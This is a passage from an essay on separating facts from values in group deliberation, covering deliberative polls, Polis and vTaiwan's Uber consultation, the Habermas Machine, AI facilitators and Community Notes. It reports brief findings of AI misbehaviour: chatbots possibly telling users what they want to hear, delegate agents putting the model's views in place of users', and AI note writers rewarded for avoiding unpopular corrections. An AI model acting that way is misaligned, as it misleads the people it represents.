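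*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment inside a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut. Some groups, chosen at random, discussed airport expansion first, while others started with a plan for towns to share tax revenue. The researchers surveyed participants between the two sessions to compare people who had discussed a topic with people who hadn't yet. Discussion changed opinions on tax sharing but hardly at all on the airport, which was a more familiar local issue. The experiment shows that the sessions changed minds, but the cause could have been new facts, other people's arguments or social pressure.

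Learning probably accounts for some of the change, then, but nobody knows how much. Surveys could help by asking about facts and values separately. A 2007 poll in Sofia, Bulgaria, about the country's Roma minority shows why separate questions would help. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, the share who agreed that Roma neighbourhoods "breed crime and disease that affect everyone" rose from 60% to 69%, but support for keeping the Roma in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%. Participants might have concluded that segregation causes the crime and disease, which is a factual claim, or they might have given more weight to fairness, but it's impossible to tell which from these answers.

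### Kahan's challenge

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, found evidence that people's values influence which facts they accept. If he is right, a group can't always settle the facts first and argue about values afterwards.

*Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2011) reports an experiment that bears directly on expert panels. The researchers showed Americans a fictional scientist with impressive credentials and an extract from his book. The credentials were the same for everyone, but in some extracts he warned of high risks from climate change and in others he said the risks were low or unproven. People were much more likely to call him a trustworthy expert when his conclusion matched the usual view among people who shared their values. The same happened with nuclear waste and with laws on carrying concealed guns.

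Perhaps these people simply knew too little science. Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic (2017) tested this idea in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, with 1,111 Americans. Some of them saw invented results from a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

In one experiment, some people saw results for a skin cream meant to treat a rash. Most of those who got better had used the cream, so it looked effective at first glance. But the rash improved in only 75% of the people who used it, against 84% of those who didn't, so the correct answer was that the cream made things worse. People who were good with numbers got this right more often. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results from cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns in public. In this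 version, skill with numbers helped people mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Those who disliked the correct answer tended to accept their first impression, even if they had the skill to work out the answer.

Kahan thought this behaviour made sense for individuals. One person's opinion about guns has almost no effect on gun policy, but that person can lose friends for holding the wrong one. A briefing won't change those incentives, and a skilled reader may use it to find better arguments for their own side.

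Other researchers have challenged both the result and its interpretation. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) repeated the numeracy test on a representative sample and reported the result in their title, *No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample*. This undercuts the claim that numerical skill makes the bias worse, but not the claim that the bias exists. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, argue that experiments of this kind often confuse the effect of political loyalty with the effect of earlier beliefs. Someone who has read ten studies finding that gun bans fail has reason to scrutinize an eleventh that finds the opposite. Conservatives and liberals have usually read different things, so they can reasonably disagree about the same table even when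 neither is protecting a political identity.

*America in One Room*, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in 2019, brought together 523 registered voters, with 844 more in a control group, according to the Stanford Center for Deliberative Democracy. Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and Bradburn (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that the parties moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. For example, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Kahan's participants sat alone at a screen, while these voters spent a long weekend talking with people from the other party. They had agreed to give up that weekend, so they may have been more open-minded than most people.

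Kahan's experiments and the polls can both be right. Kahan thought the problem affects only the minority of factual questions that have become markers of group membership. On those questions, good evidence may not be enough, and it probably matters who presents it and who else is in the room. A tool that shows each user an expert summary in private leaves out the social side of a deliberative poll, which is the part most likely to help.

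### What goes into the briefing

In a deliberative poll, organisers influence the result most through the briefing. AI mediators can avoid arguments about the briefing by not having one. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Habermas Machine starts from opinions that participants have already written.

The Stanford Center for Deliberative Democracy's *Climate and Energy* (2021), the briefing for that year's climate poll, describes four mixes of energy sources for the United States. One uses only renewables, and the others add new nuclear plants, fossil fuels with carbon capture, or large-scale biofuels. All four reach "net zero" by 2050, meaning the country puts no more greenhouse gas into the air each year than it removes. The briefing therefore offered no mix for participants who wanted slower cuts because of the cost.

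The organisers explained that most nations and much of the private sector had adopted the goal, "so we use it as a reference point in these materials". But Americans could accept this as a fact and still reject the goal. The organisers did tell participants that whether to move towards net zero at all was a key question, and anyone could oppose the individual proposals. Even so, someone who wanted slower cuts had to argue against the whole set of mixes, while supporters of net zero could compare four detailed versions of what they wanted.

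The same briefing also involved choices about which harms to mention, and where. Its background pages on coal include an estimate that air pollution from burning coal kills hundreds of thousands of people worldwide each year. That estimate is missing from the executive summary and from the box of arguments for ending coal emissions, which covers climate, the falling price of wind and solar power, and America's influence on other countries. The organisers knew that many people would not finish the long document and recommended starting with the summaries. Someone who read only the summary and the boxes would have learned that ending coal could be disastrous for mining communities, but would have missed the estimate of deaths from burning it. I doubt anyone intended this omission, which works against the tilt towards net zero.

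Choosing experts raises a similar problem, because "balance" means different things for facts and for values. A balanced panel on a value question, such as how much people should pay to protect future generations, would represent the main views among the public, but giving both sides of a factual question equal time can mislead people about the evidence. The climate briefing reports that 97% of climate scientists agree that human activity is raising temperatures, and it gives the doubters a few lines. This fairly summarizes the science, but a participant who expected equal space for both sides might think it biased. The checks also overlap. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that some of the people who vetted the briefing for a November 2025 forum on AI agents also sat on the expert panels, so they might overlook the same things on stage that they overlooked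 in the briefing.

The organisers defend the briefing material by saying that experts with different perspectives check it for balance and accuracy, and that participants can question competing experts about anything it left out. They also compare their method with ordinary polls, which record reactions to "sound bites and headlines". This is a good defence against the charge of one-sided arguments, but it works less well for options that nobody on the advisory group wanted, since participants are unlikely to ask about a choice they have never seen. A direct test would be to give randomly chosen groups different briefings, each approved by a different advisory group, and compare the final votes. If the votes differed much, the briefing would be partly determining the outcome.

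### Deliberative polls as a standard for chatbots

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls to judge how language models influence people. Users won't agree on whether a chatbot should make them more or less favourable to a wealth tax, but they might agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to change someone's mind. If chatbots move opinions in the same directions as the polls did, that is some evidence that the chatbots' influence is benign.

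The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, including the climate poll and the US part of the chatbot poll. They had 4,088 Americans rate the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talk to one of six models and then rate the proposals again. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, all since replaced by newer ones, and were not instructed to persuade. A randomly chosen quarter talked about travel instead, in case merely using a chatbot changed opinions about AI.

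Conversations about the topic lasted ten minutes on average. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the proposals about AI. The average change in a proposal's rating after the chats was positively related to its average change in the original poll, both for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for those about AI (p = 0.01). The researchers found no such relation among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, even though users rated some as much more enjoyable or accurate than others.

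The chats did not bring people closer together, however. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed (+0.03 points), whereas it shrank by 0.31 points in the original polls. Opinions overall became slightly more spread out, though not clearly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this. Another possibility is that the polls reduce polarisation because people meet their opponents, which a chatbot can't offer however accurate its facts. A ten-minute chat and a long deliberation differ in too many ways to be sure of the cause.

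The researchers acknowledge several limits to their standard. Similar changes of opinion don't prove that people changed their minds for similar reasons, and a model could sometimes inform people better than the poll did and score lower for it. The data come only from the United States and will go out of date. Experts also have to choose what goes into a briefing and can't do so neutrally. For these reasons, the researchers advise against training models to match the polls and recommend looking closely at any large difference from them, especially one that benefits the company behind the model.

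A close match can also need checking, because the benchmark only compares support for proposals. It can't distinguish a model that teaches people the same facts as the briefing from one that reflects the same values. A model that took net zero for granted might score well on the climate proposals for that reason alone. About half of the 65 proposals concern how chatbots should behave, and the standard for those comes from a forum that Meta, a chatbot maker, helped to run.

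## What happens when Polis and AI mediators leave facts and values mixed?

When Polis and AI mediators leave facts and values mixed, they can still find what a divided group agrees on, but they count a shared mistake as common ground, just as they would a shared aim. Polis and the best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, start from what participants already believe and have no step for checking it. Deliberative polls, by contrast, give people a vetted briefing before they choose.

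### How Polis finds agreement

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain the method. An organiser poses a broad question, often with a few statements to start people off, and the rest works like this:

1. Participants write short statements, ideally with one idea in each. Nobody can reply to a statement, so someone who thinks it false has to write a competing one.
2. Other participants see the statements one at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. The software chooses the next statement partly at random, but favours those that are new, popular or useful for telling people's opinions apart.
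3. The votes go into a vote matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree counts as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. The software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement and drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven.
4. Principal components analysis, a technique that finds the directions along which the votes differ most, reduces the matrix to two dimensions. Each participant becomes a point on a map, close to people who voted the same way.
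5. A clustering method called K-means divides the map into two to five opinion groups, depending on which number separates people best.
6. For each statement, the software estimates how often each group agrees and multiplies the results.

The formulas for the last step are

$$P(g,c) = \frac{1 + N_{\text{agree}}(g,c)}{2 + N(g,c)} \qquad\qquad C(c) = \prod_{g} P(g,c)$$

*N*<sub>agree</sub>*(g, c)* is the number of people in group *g* who agreed with statement *c*, and *N(g, c)* is the number who voted on it, including those who passed. The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from pushing the rate to an extreme. For example, three votes that all agree give 80%, and no votes give 50%. The consensus score, *C(c)*, is high only if every group tends to agree.

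None of these steps uses the words of a statement, and Small and colleagues note that the same method would work on pictures or sound. Ignoring the words made it easy to use Polis in Chinese, but it also means the software can't distinguish a forecast from a moral principle. The opinion groups also mix facts and values. Two people may land in different groups because they want different things, or because they want the same thing but have heard different facts.

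### A shared mistake can outrank a contested value

Suppose the village with the flood problem uses Polis and two opinion groups emerge. The percentages below are invented and already smoothed.

| Statement | Kind of claim | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The dam upstream caused last winter's flood" | Factual, false | 80% | 70% | 0.56 |
| "Dry homes matter more than the view of the river" | Value | 90% | 50% | 0.45 |
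| "Sandbags failed in both of the last two floods" | Factual, true | 95% | 30% | 0.29 |

The false statement about the dam comes first. The true statement about sandbags comes last because group B doesn't believe it.

If group A had 800 members and group B had 200, and everyone voted, 82% of the village would agree with the value statement and 78% with the false one, so a simple count would put the value statement first. The consensus score reverses the order because it multiplies the two groups' agreement rates, and group B is split over the value statement. This is a sensible way to keep a large group from outvoting a small one on a value claim, but it also ranks a factual error higher for being popular in both groups. Community Notes also favors agreement between opposing sides, though it uses a different formula and its notes are supposed to give evidence.

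A high score is useful because it shows that agreement was common in every group among the people who voted. It doesn't show that the voters had any evidence, that they resemble the public, or that they cared much about the statement, although Small and colleagues planned to let participants mark statements that mattered to them. A mixed claim such as "the riverbank is unsafe" can score well even if the people who agree with it have very different risks in mind.

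Corrections can also miss early voters, who won't see a later statement about the real cause of the flood unless they come back to the site.

### Uber in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis was in vTaiwan, a consultation process that civic-minded programmers developed with Taiwan's government. In the summer of 2015 it took up uberX, Uber's service for people driving passengers in their own cars. Small and colleagues report that nearly 2,000 people took part, about 100 of whom wrote almost 200 statements. Moderators removed unclear, irrelevant or repetitive statements, leaving 98, and 1,238 participants voted often enough to be counted. The organisers had invited taxi and Uber drivers and advertised on Facebook, so the participants were not a random sample. *Sorting a Public?*, a study of the same consultation, examines how users, moderators and the algorithm shaped the issue.

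The votes on Uber in Taiwan revealed two groups, one for the company and one against. They disagreed about whether Uber's drivers were safer and whether the company was already regulated enough, but agreed that safety was a top priority and that regulation should be fair. The votes had partly separated facts from values, although no one had asked for this. An official could have concluded from the results that Taiwan needed accident statistics more than another debate about aims.

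The groups shared some factual beliefs too. Uber published its own analysis of the votes, which includes these statements:

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Voters | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sharing economy reduces waste | 87% | 413 | Factual |
| Uber's business model can create flexible jobs | 87% | 417 | Factual |
| Booking by app makes deliberate detours less likely | 84% | 415 | Factual |
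| Safety comes first | 94% | 471 | Value |
| Rules should be fair and not protect vested interests | 86% | 429 | Value, with a call for action |
| uberX drivers should carry passenger insurance | 92% | 555 | Action choice |

These figures are shares of everyone who voted on a statement, not consensus scores, and Uber chose which statements to highlight. In the original Chinese, most of the statements begin with "I feel" or "I think", which makes a testable claim about detours sound like a matter of taste.

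Uber also reported that 83% of people who had used its service, and 45% of those who never had, would feel safe with an uberX driver who had no professional licence, because the app records every trip. The company concluded that riding with Uber builds trust. That may be right, but people who already trusted Uber were also more likely to try it.

On 27 August 2015, officials, Uber, taxi companies and members of the public met to discuss the results. The transcript on archive.tw (2015) shows that the votes had done little to settle the factual questions. A transport official accepted that uberX put idle private cars to use, but argued that it would also leave full-time taxis idle, since Taiwan's cities already had too many. If so, the statement about waste, which had 87% agreement, counted the private cars put to use but not the taxis left idle. Another speaker objected to the popular view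 that Uber's drivers are not employees, saying that "this is not decided by public opinion, but by law". When people cited Uber's customer satisfaction, the same speaker replied that most people drawn into pyramid schemes are very satisfied too.

The discussion of insurance shows the difference between agreeing on an aim and establishing a fact. Almost everyone wanted passengers to be insured, and Uber said it provided NT$20 million of extra cover. When a speaker asked which company had issued the policy, Uber's representatives couldn't say and hadn't brought a copy. They added that nobody had made a claim so far and promised to send the policy to a minister's office. More votes would not have helped, because answering the question required the policy document.

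### Who turned the agreed aims into rules?

The organisers condensed the results into six joint recommendations, and the moderator admitted at the meeting that some of them contradicted each other. Audrey Tang, who helped run vTaiwan and later became Taiwan's digital minister, said in an interview on archive.tw that the organisers then asked each interested party whether it would compromise. Uber agreed to give the government its insurance terms. A taxi company offered to launch a new class of taxi to compete with Uber if the government allowed surge pricing (higher fares when demand is high), and the transport minister accepted.

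Some rules did change. In another interview on archive.tw, Tang credited the consultation with the new class of taxi, which could use surge pricing. According to Shareable, an online magazine, the government stopped requiring every taxi to be yellow and allowed high-end taxis booked by app, provided they did not undercut existing services. None of the agreed statements in Uber's analysis includes that last condition. Officials made a value judgment in setting it, because it protects existing taxis from cheaper competition.

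The dispute over Uber continued. Tang summed up the consensus as a demand that Uber pay taxes, display its registration and provide proof of insurance, and said uberX had not yet met it. Fortune (2016) reported that in November 2016 Uber asked Taiwan's president to let the people decide whether they wanted its services. That same week, transport authorities said they would ask Apple and Google to remove its apps. In early December, the Taipei Times (2016) reported that lawmakers from all parties had agreed to raise the fines for illegal operators. The ministry said it had still not seen details of the insurance Uber was arranging. Later that month, the Taipei Times listed the ministry's three demands as regulation, tax and insurance, which were close to the 2015 consensus. It also cited a poll in which 76.4% of residents of Taiwan's six largest municipalities wanted Uber to stay.

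Uber later returned by working with car rental companies. Two years after that, the ministry proposed new rules for rental cars, and Uber complained in *Service Continues* that the consultation had excluded drivers, consumers and platforms.

Polis helped identify widely shared aims, some of which became law, but ministers, officials and lawmakers chose the rules. They also had to answer the factual questions or act without answers.

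### The Habermas Machine

An AI mediator can work with what people write, which Polis can't. The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, turns a small group's opinions into a single statement that the group can endorse. Tessler and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Each participant writes a short opinion on a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?"
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group, perhaps 32.
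3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. The system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings. It uses the Schulze method, which compares the candidates in pairs and picks a statement that beats every other one, if there is such a statement.
5. The participants see the leading candidates, rank them for real and write critiques of the winner.
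6. The system drafts revised statements using the critiques and holds another simulated election. The participants rank the new leaders and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The developers published a trial in 2024, with British participants in groups of up to five. People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements won more approval than the first versions, which reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers. The revisions gave minorities extra weight. When the researchers tested the system with parts removed, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements. The language models were already old and small at the time, but the one that predicted rankings did so better than a large general-purpose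 model because the researchers had trained it on people's actual rankings.

The trial measured endorsement, which is weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose four of five participants wrongly believe that no country lets 16-year-olds vote in national elections. A draft that repeats the claim may do well in the simulated election because those four are likely to rank it highly. The fifth can object in a critique, and the language model may even be able to point out that Austria's voting age is 16. But the system still picks the revision it predicts the group will prefer, so a correction survives only if it is popular. Leaving the claim out may be the easiest way to please all five, but then the four who believe it don't learn that it is false.

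Tessler and colleagues acknowledged the gap in January 2026. They wrote that the original design had "deliberately bracketed" the quality of the information behind a discussion in order to concentrate on combining opinions fairly. They propose several ways to add it:

- Before the group meets, an AI assistant could help each person learn about the topic and test their assumptions. It could use a set of balanced material that people had vetted in advance, or search the web.
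- An AI coach could ask clarifying questions to help people put their own views into words.
- Participants could challenge one another's factual claims in a separate discussion, with an AI system to find sources. The machine's voting method would then pick out the corrections with broad support to show to the whole group.

The separate discussion comes closest to splitting facts from values, because it gives factual claims their own place. But it would still select corrections by agreement, so an accurate but unpopular correction could fail there too. Tessler and colleagues also warn that an assistant could lead people towards a predetermined conclusion, or silence a minority under the pretext of improving the discussion.

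A newer system, described in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), adds another source of confusion. It is a public website where AI agents deliberate for absent users. Each agent interviews its user, then writes opinions and ranks group statements on the user's behalf. The researchers measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those based on an interview about the topic averaged 0.649, though there were only 33 of these. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The researchers suspect that the model's own view of a topic was replacing the user's. If so, a factual claim that appears in most of the opinions may have come from the model rather than any user.

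They also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, and none was best at both representing the participants and giving a policymaker something to act on. Taiwan had a similar problem with "Safety comes first", which is easy to accept partly because it doesn't commit anyone to a particular rule.

### Two experiments with AI in group discussions

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had 879 people, working in groups of three, help decide how to donate $7,200 across nine charities. In each of three rounds, participants privately divided a budget between three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes and then divided it again. The more a group agreed, the more its choices counted towards the donations.

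The first study, with 204 people, compared facilitators based on three small models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The second, with 675 people, used only Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared a facilitator that summarised the discussion, one that followed a list of principles for avoiding common failures, and no facilitator.

Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because the median group reached the top of the scale, which left little room for improvement. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. Yet people's shares of the conversation were about as unequal as before, and groups in the second study sent slightly fewer messages when a facilitator was present.

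The facilitators also affected where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the principles-based facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but chance alone would rarely produce differences this large (p < 0.001). Based on the transcripts, they think the facilitators drew attention to unusual proposals by repeating them, which would mean that a summary can change a decision without adding any fact or argument.

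The researchers in this experiment measured each decision by how people divided the money, and did not use their transcripts or survey answers to separate beliefs from priorities. A participant who gave less to the Global Fund for Women may have come to doubt what the charity achieves or decided that another cause matters more. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by asking everyone what they thought each charity would do with $1,000 and, separately, how much they valued that result.

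Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, used AI before the discussion instead of during it. In their experiment, 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three discussed work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or federal funding for public broadcasting. Everyone first read a short neutral factual briefing. Some then spent seven minutes reflecting with a chatbot, some reflected alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The groups then talked by text for ten minutes.

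A language model scored each message for qualities such as giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for consensus. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than groups that had reflected alone. The 0.31 gap means that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored higher than the median video group. The benefit was mostly in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

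This experiment came closer to separating facts from values. Participants answered questions about what they knew about the policy, what they didn't know and what they were assuming, which separates knowledge from guesswork, but they weren't asked to separate either from their priorities. People who reflected alone answered the same questions, but their discussions were no better than those of the video groups, so the questions alone can't explain the improvement. The chatbot didn't settle any facts either. It had no web access and was instructed to suggest a search when someone asked a factual question.

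Like the charity study's results, these don't separate beliefs from priorities. More people changed their rating of the policy while reflecting with the chatbot (30%) than while reflecting alone (23%) or watching the video (17%), but the survey didn't measure whether they had changed their mind about the facts or about what matters. The quality score has a similar limitation, because a message can score well for giving careful reasons even if its facts are wrong.

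### The case for leaving facts and values together

People often argue by telling a story, and a story can lose its point when it is split into facts and values. At the meeting in Taiwan, the chairman of a taxi association held up the licence that drivers get only after a police check. He then said he had arrived by taxi and the government building's staff had refused to let the car in. "You see how our society views taxis like this," he said. Splitting his story could produce a factual claim about the entrance and a value claim that taxi drivers deserve respect. Neither conveys his complaint that the government demanded more of licensed drivers than of Uber drivers and still treated them as unwelcome.

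Sorting can also favour people who already talk like experts. People with more education and political knowledge made fewer mistakes in the survey tests of telling facts from opinions, so they would have an advantage if a tool made participants label their own claims. Having AI label the claims may not remove that advantage. Tessler and colleagues warn that a model may misjudge the preferences of people who struggle to express themselves or who write in non-standard English, and a model that sorts claims could easily have the same weakness. The record might then omit people whose experience doesn't fit a category, even though a government may need to hear about a real problem that someone has described badly.

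Some evidence suggests that hearing people give their reasons in their own voices helps others understand their perspectives. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, asked 44 students to draft policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers that would win broad support. An AI system predicted how 90 people it had interviewed would respond to each draft. Some students saw only the predicted levels of support, while others could also listen to clips of the interviewees describing their experiences and reasons. Those who could listen reported understanding other perspectives better, and their drafts acknowledged more points of view. But the experiment didn't test setting out facts and values separately, so it doesn't show whether the clips work better than that.

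These are good reasons to let people speak in their own way, but weaker ones for publishing a list of agreed statements without checking the factual ones. An organiser can collect whole stories first, then check the factual claims that a decision depends on, though that takes time.

Stories can also favour the more powerful side. Uber's presentation in Taiwan featured a contented single mother who drove for the company. One speaker compared this to seeing the new bride smile but not the ex-wife cry, meaning the existing taxi drivers. The meeting never established how much those drivers earned. The transport official put it at a little over NT$20,000 a month but conceded that drivers might under-report their income. Another participant cited an old news report that drivers took in NT$90,000 but kept only NT$30,000 after the taxi companies' cut. Uber said its drivers could match the pay of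 an ordinary NT$22,000 job in fewer hours.

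## Can people with opposed politics settle facts together, as in Community Notes?

Unlike Polis, Community Notes asks contributors to back factual claims with sources. The social network X shows a volunteer's note on a misleading post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Political opponents settle facts this way, but they agree much more often about scams than about elections or immigration, where a divided group most needs help.

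### From a request to a displayed note

Suppose a post on X says a video of a flooded high street was filmed yesterday, when it is several years old. Any user with a verified phone number can request a note. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Request a Note* that in May 2025 a post needed five requests before X alerted its "top writers", contributors whose earlier notes had done well. Only about 6% of posts with any requests reached that threshold. Among the English-language posts that did, those making definite claims were more likely to receive a note, and political posts were less likely.

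Since September 2025, AI writers have also been able to propose notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the system at SpaceXAI, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. X sorts posts into feeds for the AI writers based on requests for notes and other signs of doubt, such as users asking X's chatbot whether a post is true. The smallest feed averages 428 posts a day, each with several requests. The largest has about 24,000 a day, and one indirect sign of doubt is enough to get a post into it.

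A person or an AI system then writes something like "This video is from 2019" and links to the original. At first, only contributors can see the note. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and in practice it needs at least ten ratings before X will display it. As new ratings arrive, the software recalculates whether the note qualifies, so a displayed note can disappear. X normally stops rescoring a note after two weeks.

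### How the software reads the ratings

Until 28 February 2022, the system used a simple majority rule, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Under that rule, the larger camp could push through any note it liked. The newer software tries to predict each rating instead:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The left side is the predicted rating of note *n* by rater *u*, where helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The terms on the right are:

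- *μ*, a general average
- *i<sub>u</sub>*, the rater's leniency
- *i<sub>n</sub>*, the note's own quality, meaning the approval it gets whatever the rater's viewpoint
- *f<sub>u</sub> f<sub>n</sub>*, the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's, which is positive if they are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides

The software estimates each rater's viewpoint from the ratings alone, with no labels for left or right, and places people who rate alike close together. It chooses the numbers for viewpoints and note quality that best predict the ratings, with a penalty on large numbers. The penalty is five times as heavy on quality as on viewpoints, so the software attributes approval to shared viewpoint where it can and attributes only the remainder to the note's quality.

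In this invented example, 90 raters are in one camp (*f<sub>u</sub>* = −1) and 10 are in the other (*f<sub>u</sub>* = +1). All have average leniency (*i<sub>u</sub>* = 0), the general average is 0.3, and the calculation ignores the penalty.

| Note | Larger camp: helpful | Smaller camp: helpful | All ratings | Viewpoint *f<sub>n</sub>* | Quality *i<sub>n</sub>* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, and both camps like it | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.50 |
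| True, but the smaller camp dislikes it | 100% | 30% | 93% | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| False, but both camps believe it | 75% | 85% | 76% | +0.05 | 0.50 |

For the second note, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 1.0 in the larger camp and 0.3 + 0.35 − 0.35 = 0.3 in the smaller one, which matches the ratings exactly.

X displays a note if its quality is at least 0.4, according to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026). *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) adds that the note's viewpoint must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The real system has further filters, but under these two rules the first and third notes would appear and the second would not, although 93% of its ratings were favourable. Like the Polis score, the formula ignores the note's text, so any protection against the false third note has to come from the raters.

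### Keeping opinion out

Raters can separate facts from opinion to some extent. When they rate a note unhelpful, one reason they can choose is that it contains opinion or speculation.

AI writers face a further check before volunteers see any of their notes. A program called ClaimOpinion predicts whether people will find a note helpful, based on whether it addresses the claims in the post without adding opinion. X's developers built it from DistilRoBERTa, a small language model released in 2019. They trained it on past notes to predict which tags raters had chosen and whether each note had ended up being shown.

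X uses ClaimOpinion to decide which AI writers to admit. A new writer submits trial notes, and X examines the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a separate program's check for harassment and abuse. ClaimOpinion then scores the notes. At least 30% must score above the bottom fifth of displayed notes, and no more than 30% may fall in the bottom twentieth. This standard is low, since a writer can pass with 35 of its 50 notes in the bottom fifth. Of 65 accounts that began the process, five failed on their ClaimOpinion scores and 13 never submitted enough notes.

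ClaimOpinion has no independent standard for telling facts from opinions, because it learned from raters' tags and verdicts. In Pew's survey, people who mistook a factual statement for an opinion mostly disagreed with it. If raters make the same mistake, the program may have learned to give lower scores to factual notes that one side dislikes. Developers could check for this by running it on notes that people from both sides had carefully sorted into fact and opinion.

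In Collaborative Notes, a newer feature that X introduced in February 2026, an AI system drafts a note and revises it in response to contributors' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, used a language model to sort more than 10,000 of these suggestions. Value judgments made up 6.7% of them, and the AI system adopted only 1.2% of those, compared with 37.7% of the criticisms of sources. Another 21.4% of suggestions were about whether the post needed a note at all. That question isn't purely factual either, and contributors have to answer it for every note.

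### What AI writers changed

AI writers were a small part of the system at first. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that they wrote 7.4% of all notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of the AI-written notes, more than double the rate for notes by people.

According to Miller and colleagues, by June 2026 SpaceXAI's own AI writer, the Community Writer, was writing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. That increase includes notes by people, and other changes to the system may have contributed to it. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% only from people, so AI seems to have added to human work more than it replaced it.

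AI systems can write notes, but human raters are still the adjudicators. They decide which notes X displays, and the same scoring rules apply whether a person or an AI wrote the note.

But AI influences which notes the crowd judges. The Community Writer drafts several versions of a note, uses ClaimOpinion to pick the best, and discards drafts that other models predict will fail. One of its two writing models had extra training on what people had found helpful in the past. After a note is posted, another program checks its ratings every minute and may delete it after as few as three ratings. X also rewards popularity by letting writers with higher hit rates post more notes. A writer's hit rate is the share of its notes that X displays minus the share that raters reject. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

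These measures save volunteers' time, since the Community Writer uses only 22% of all ratings. But they also give AI writers an incentive to avoid accurate corrections that one side would vote down. People can still write those notes if they notice the post.

Li and Bakker (2026), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built their own AI note writer and ran it on X for three months. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* compares its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings.

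X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes (13%) than of the human ones (18%), but AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and the scoring formula holds back notes that have few, so Li and Bakker also looked at individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, left-leaning and neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When the researchers counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes again scored slightly higher for quality (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many would have qualified for display was too small to rule out chance.

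The AI did especially well on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources exist, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Raters' tags suggested that they found its notes less opinionated and better sourced. So AI can write notes that appeal to both camps, though these notes impressed the right much less than the left. The study measured what raters thought of the notes, not whether the notes were true.

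### Are displayed notes accurate, and do they work?

Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* that checked Community Notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. This is good evidence that a crowd can get facts right on a divisive subject. But the study covers only one subject, on which writers had a large body of published research to cite, and it predates the AI note writers.

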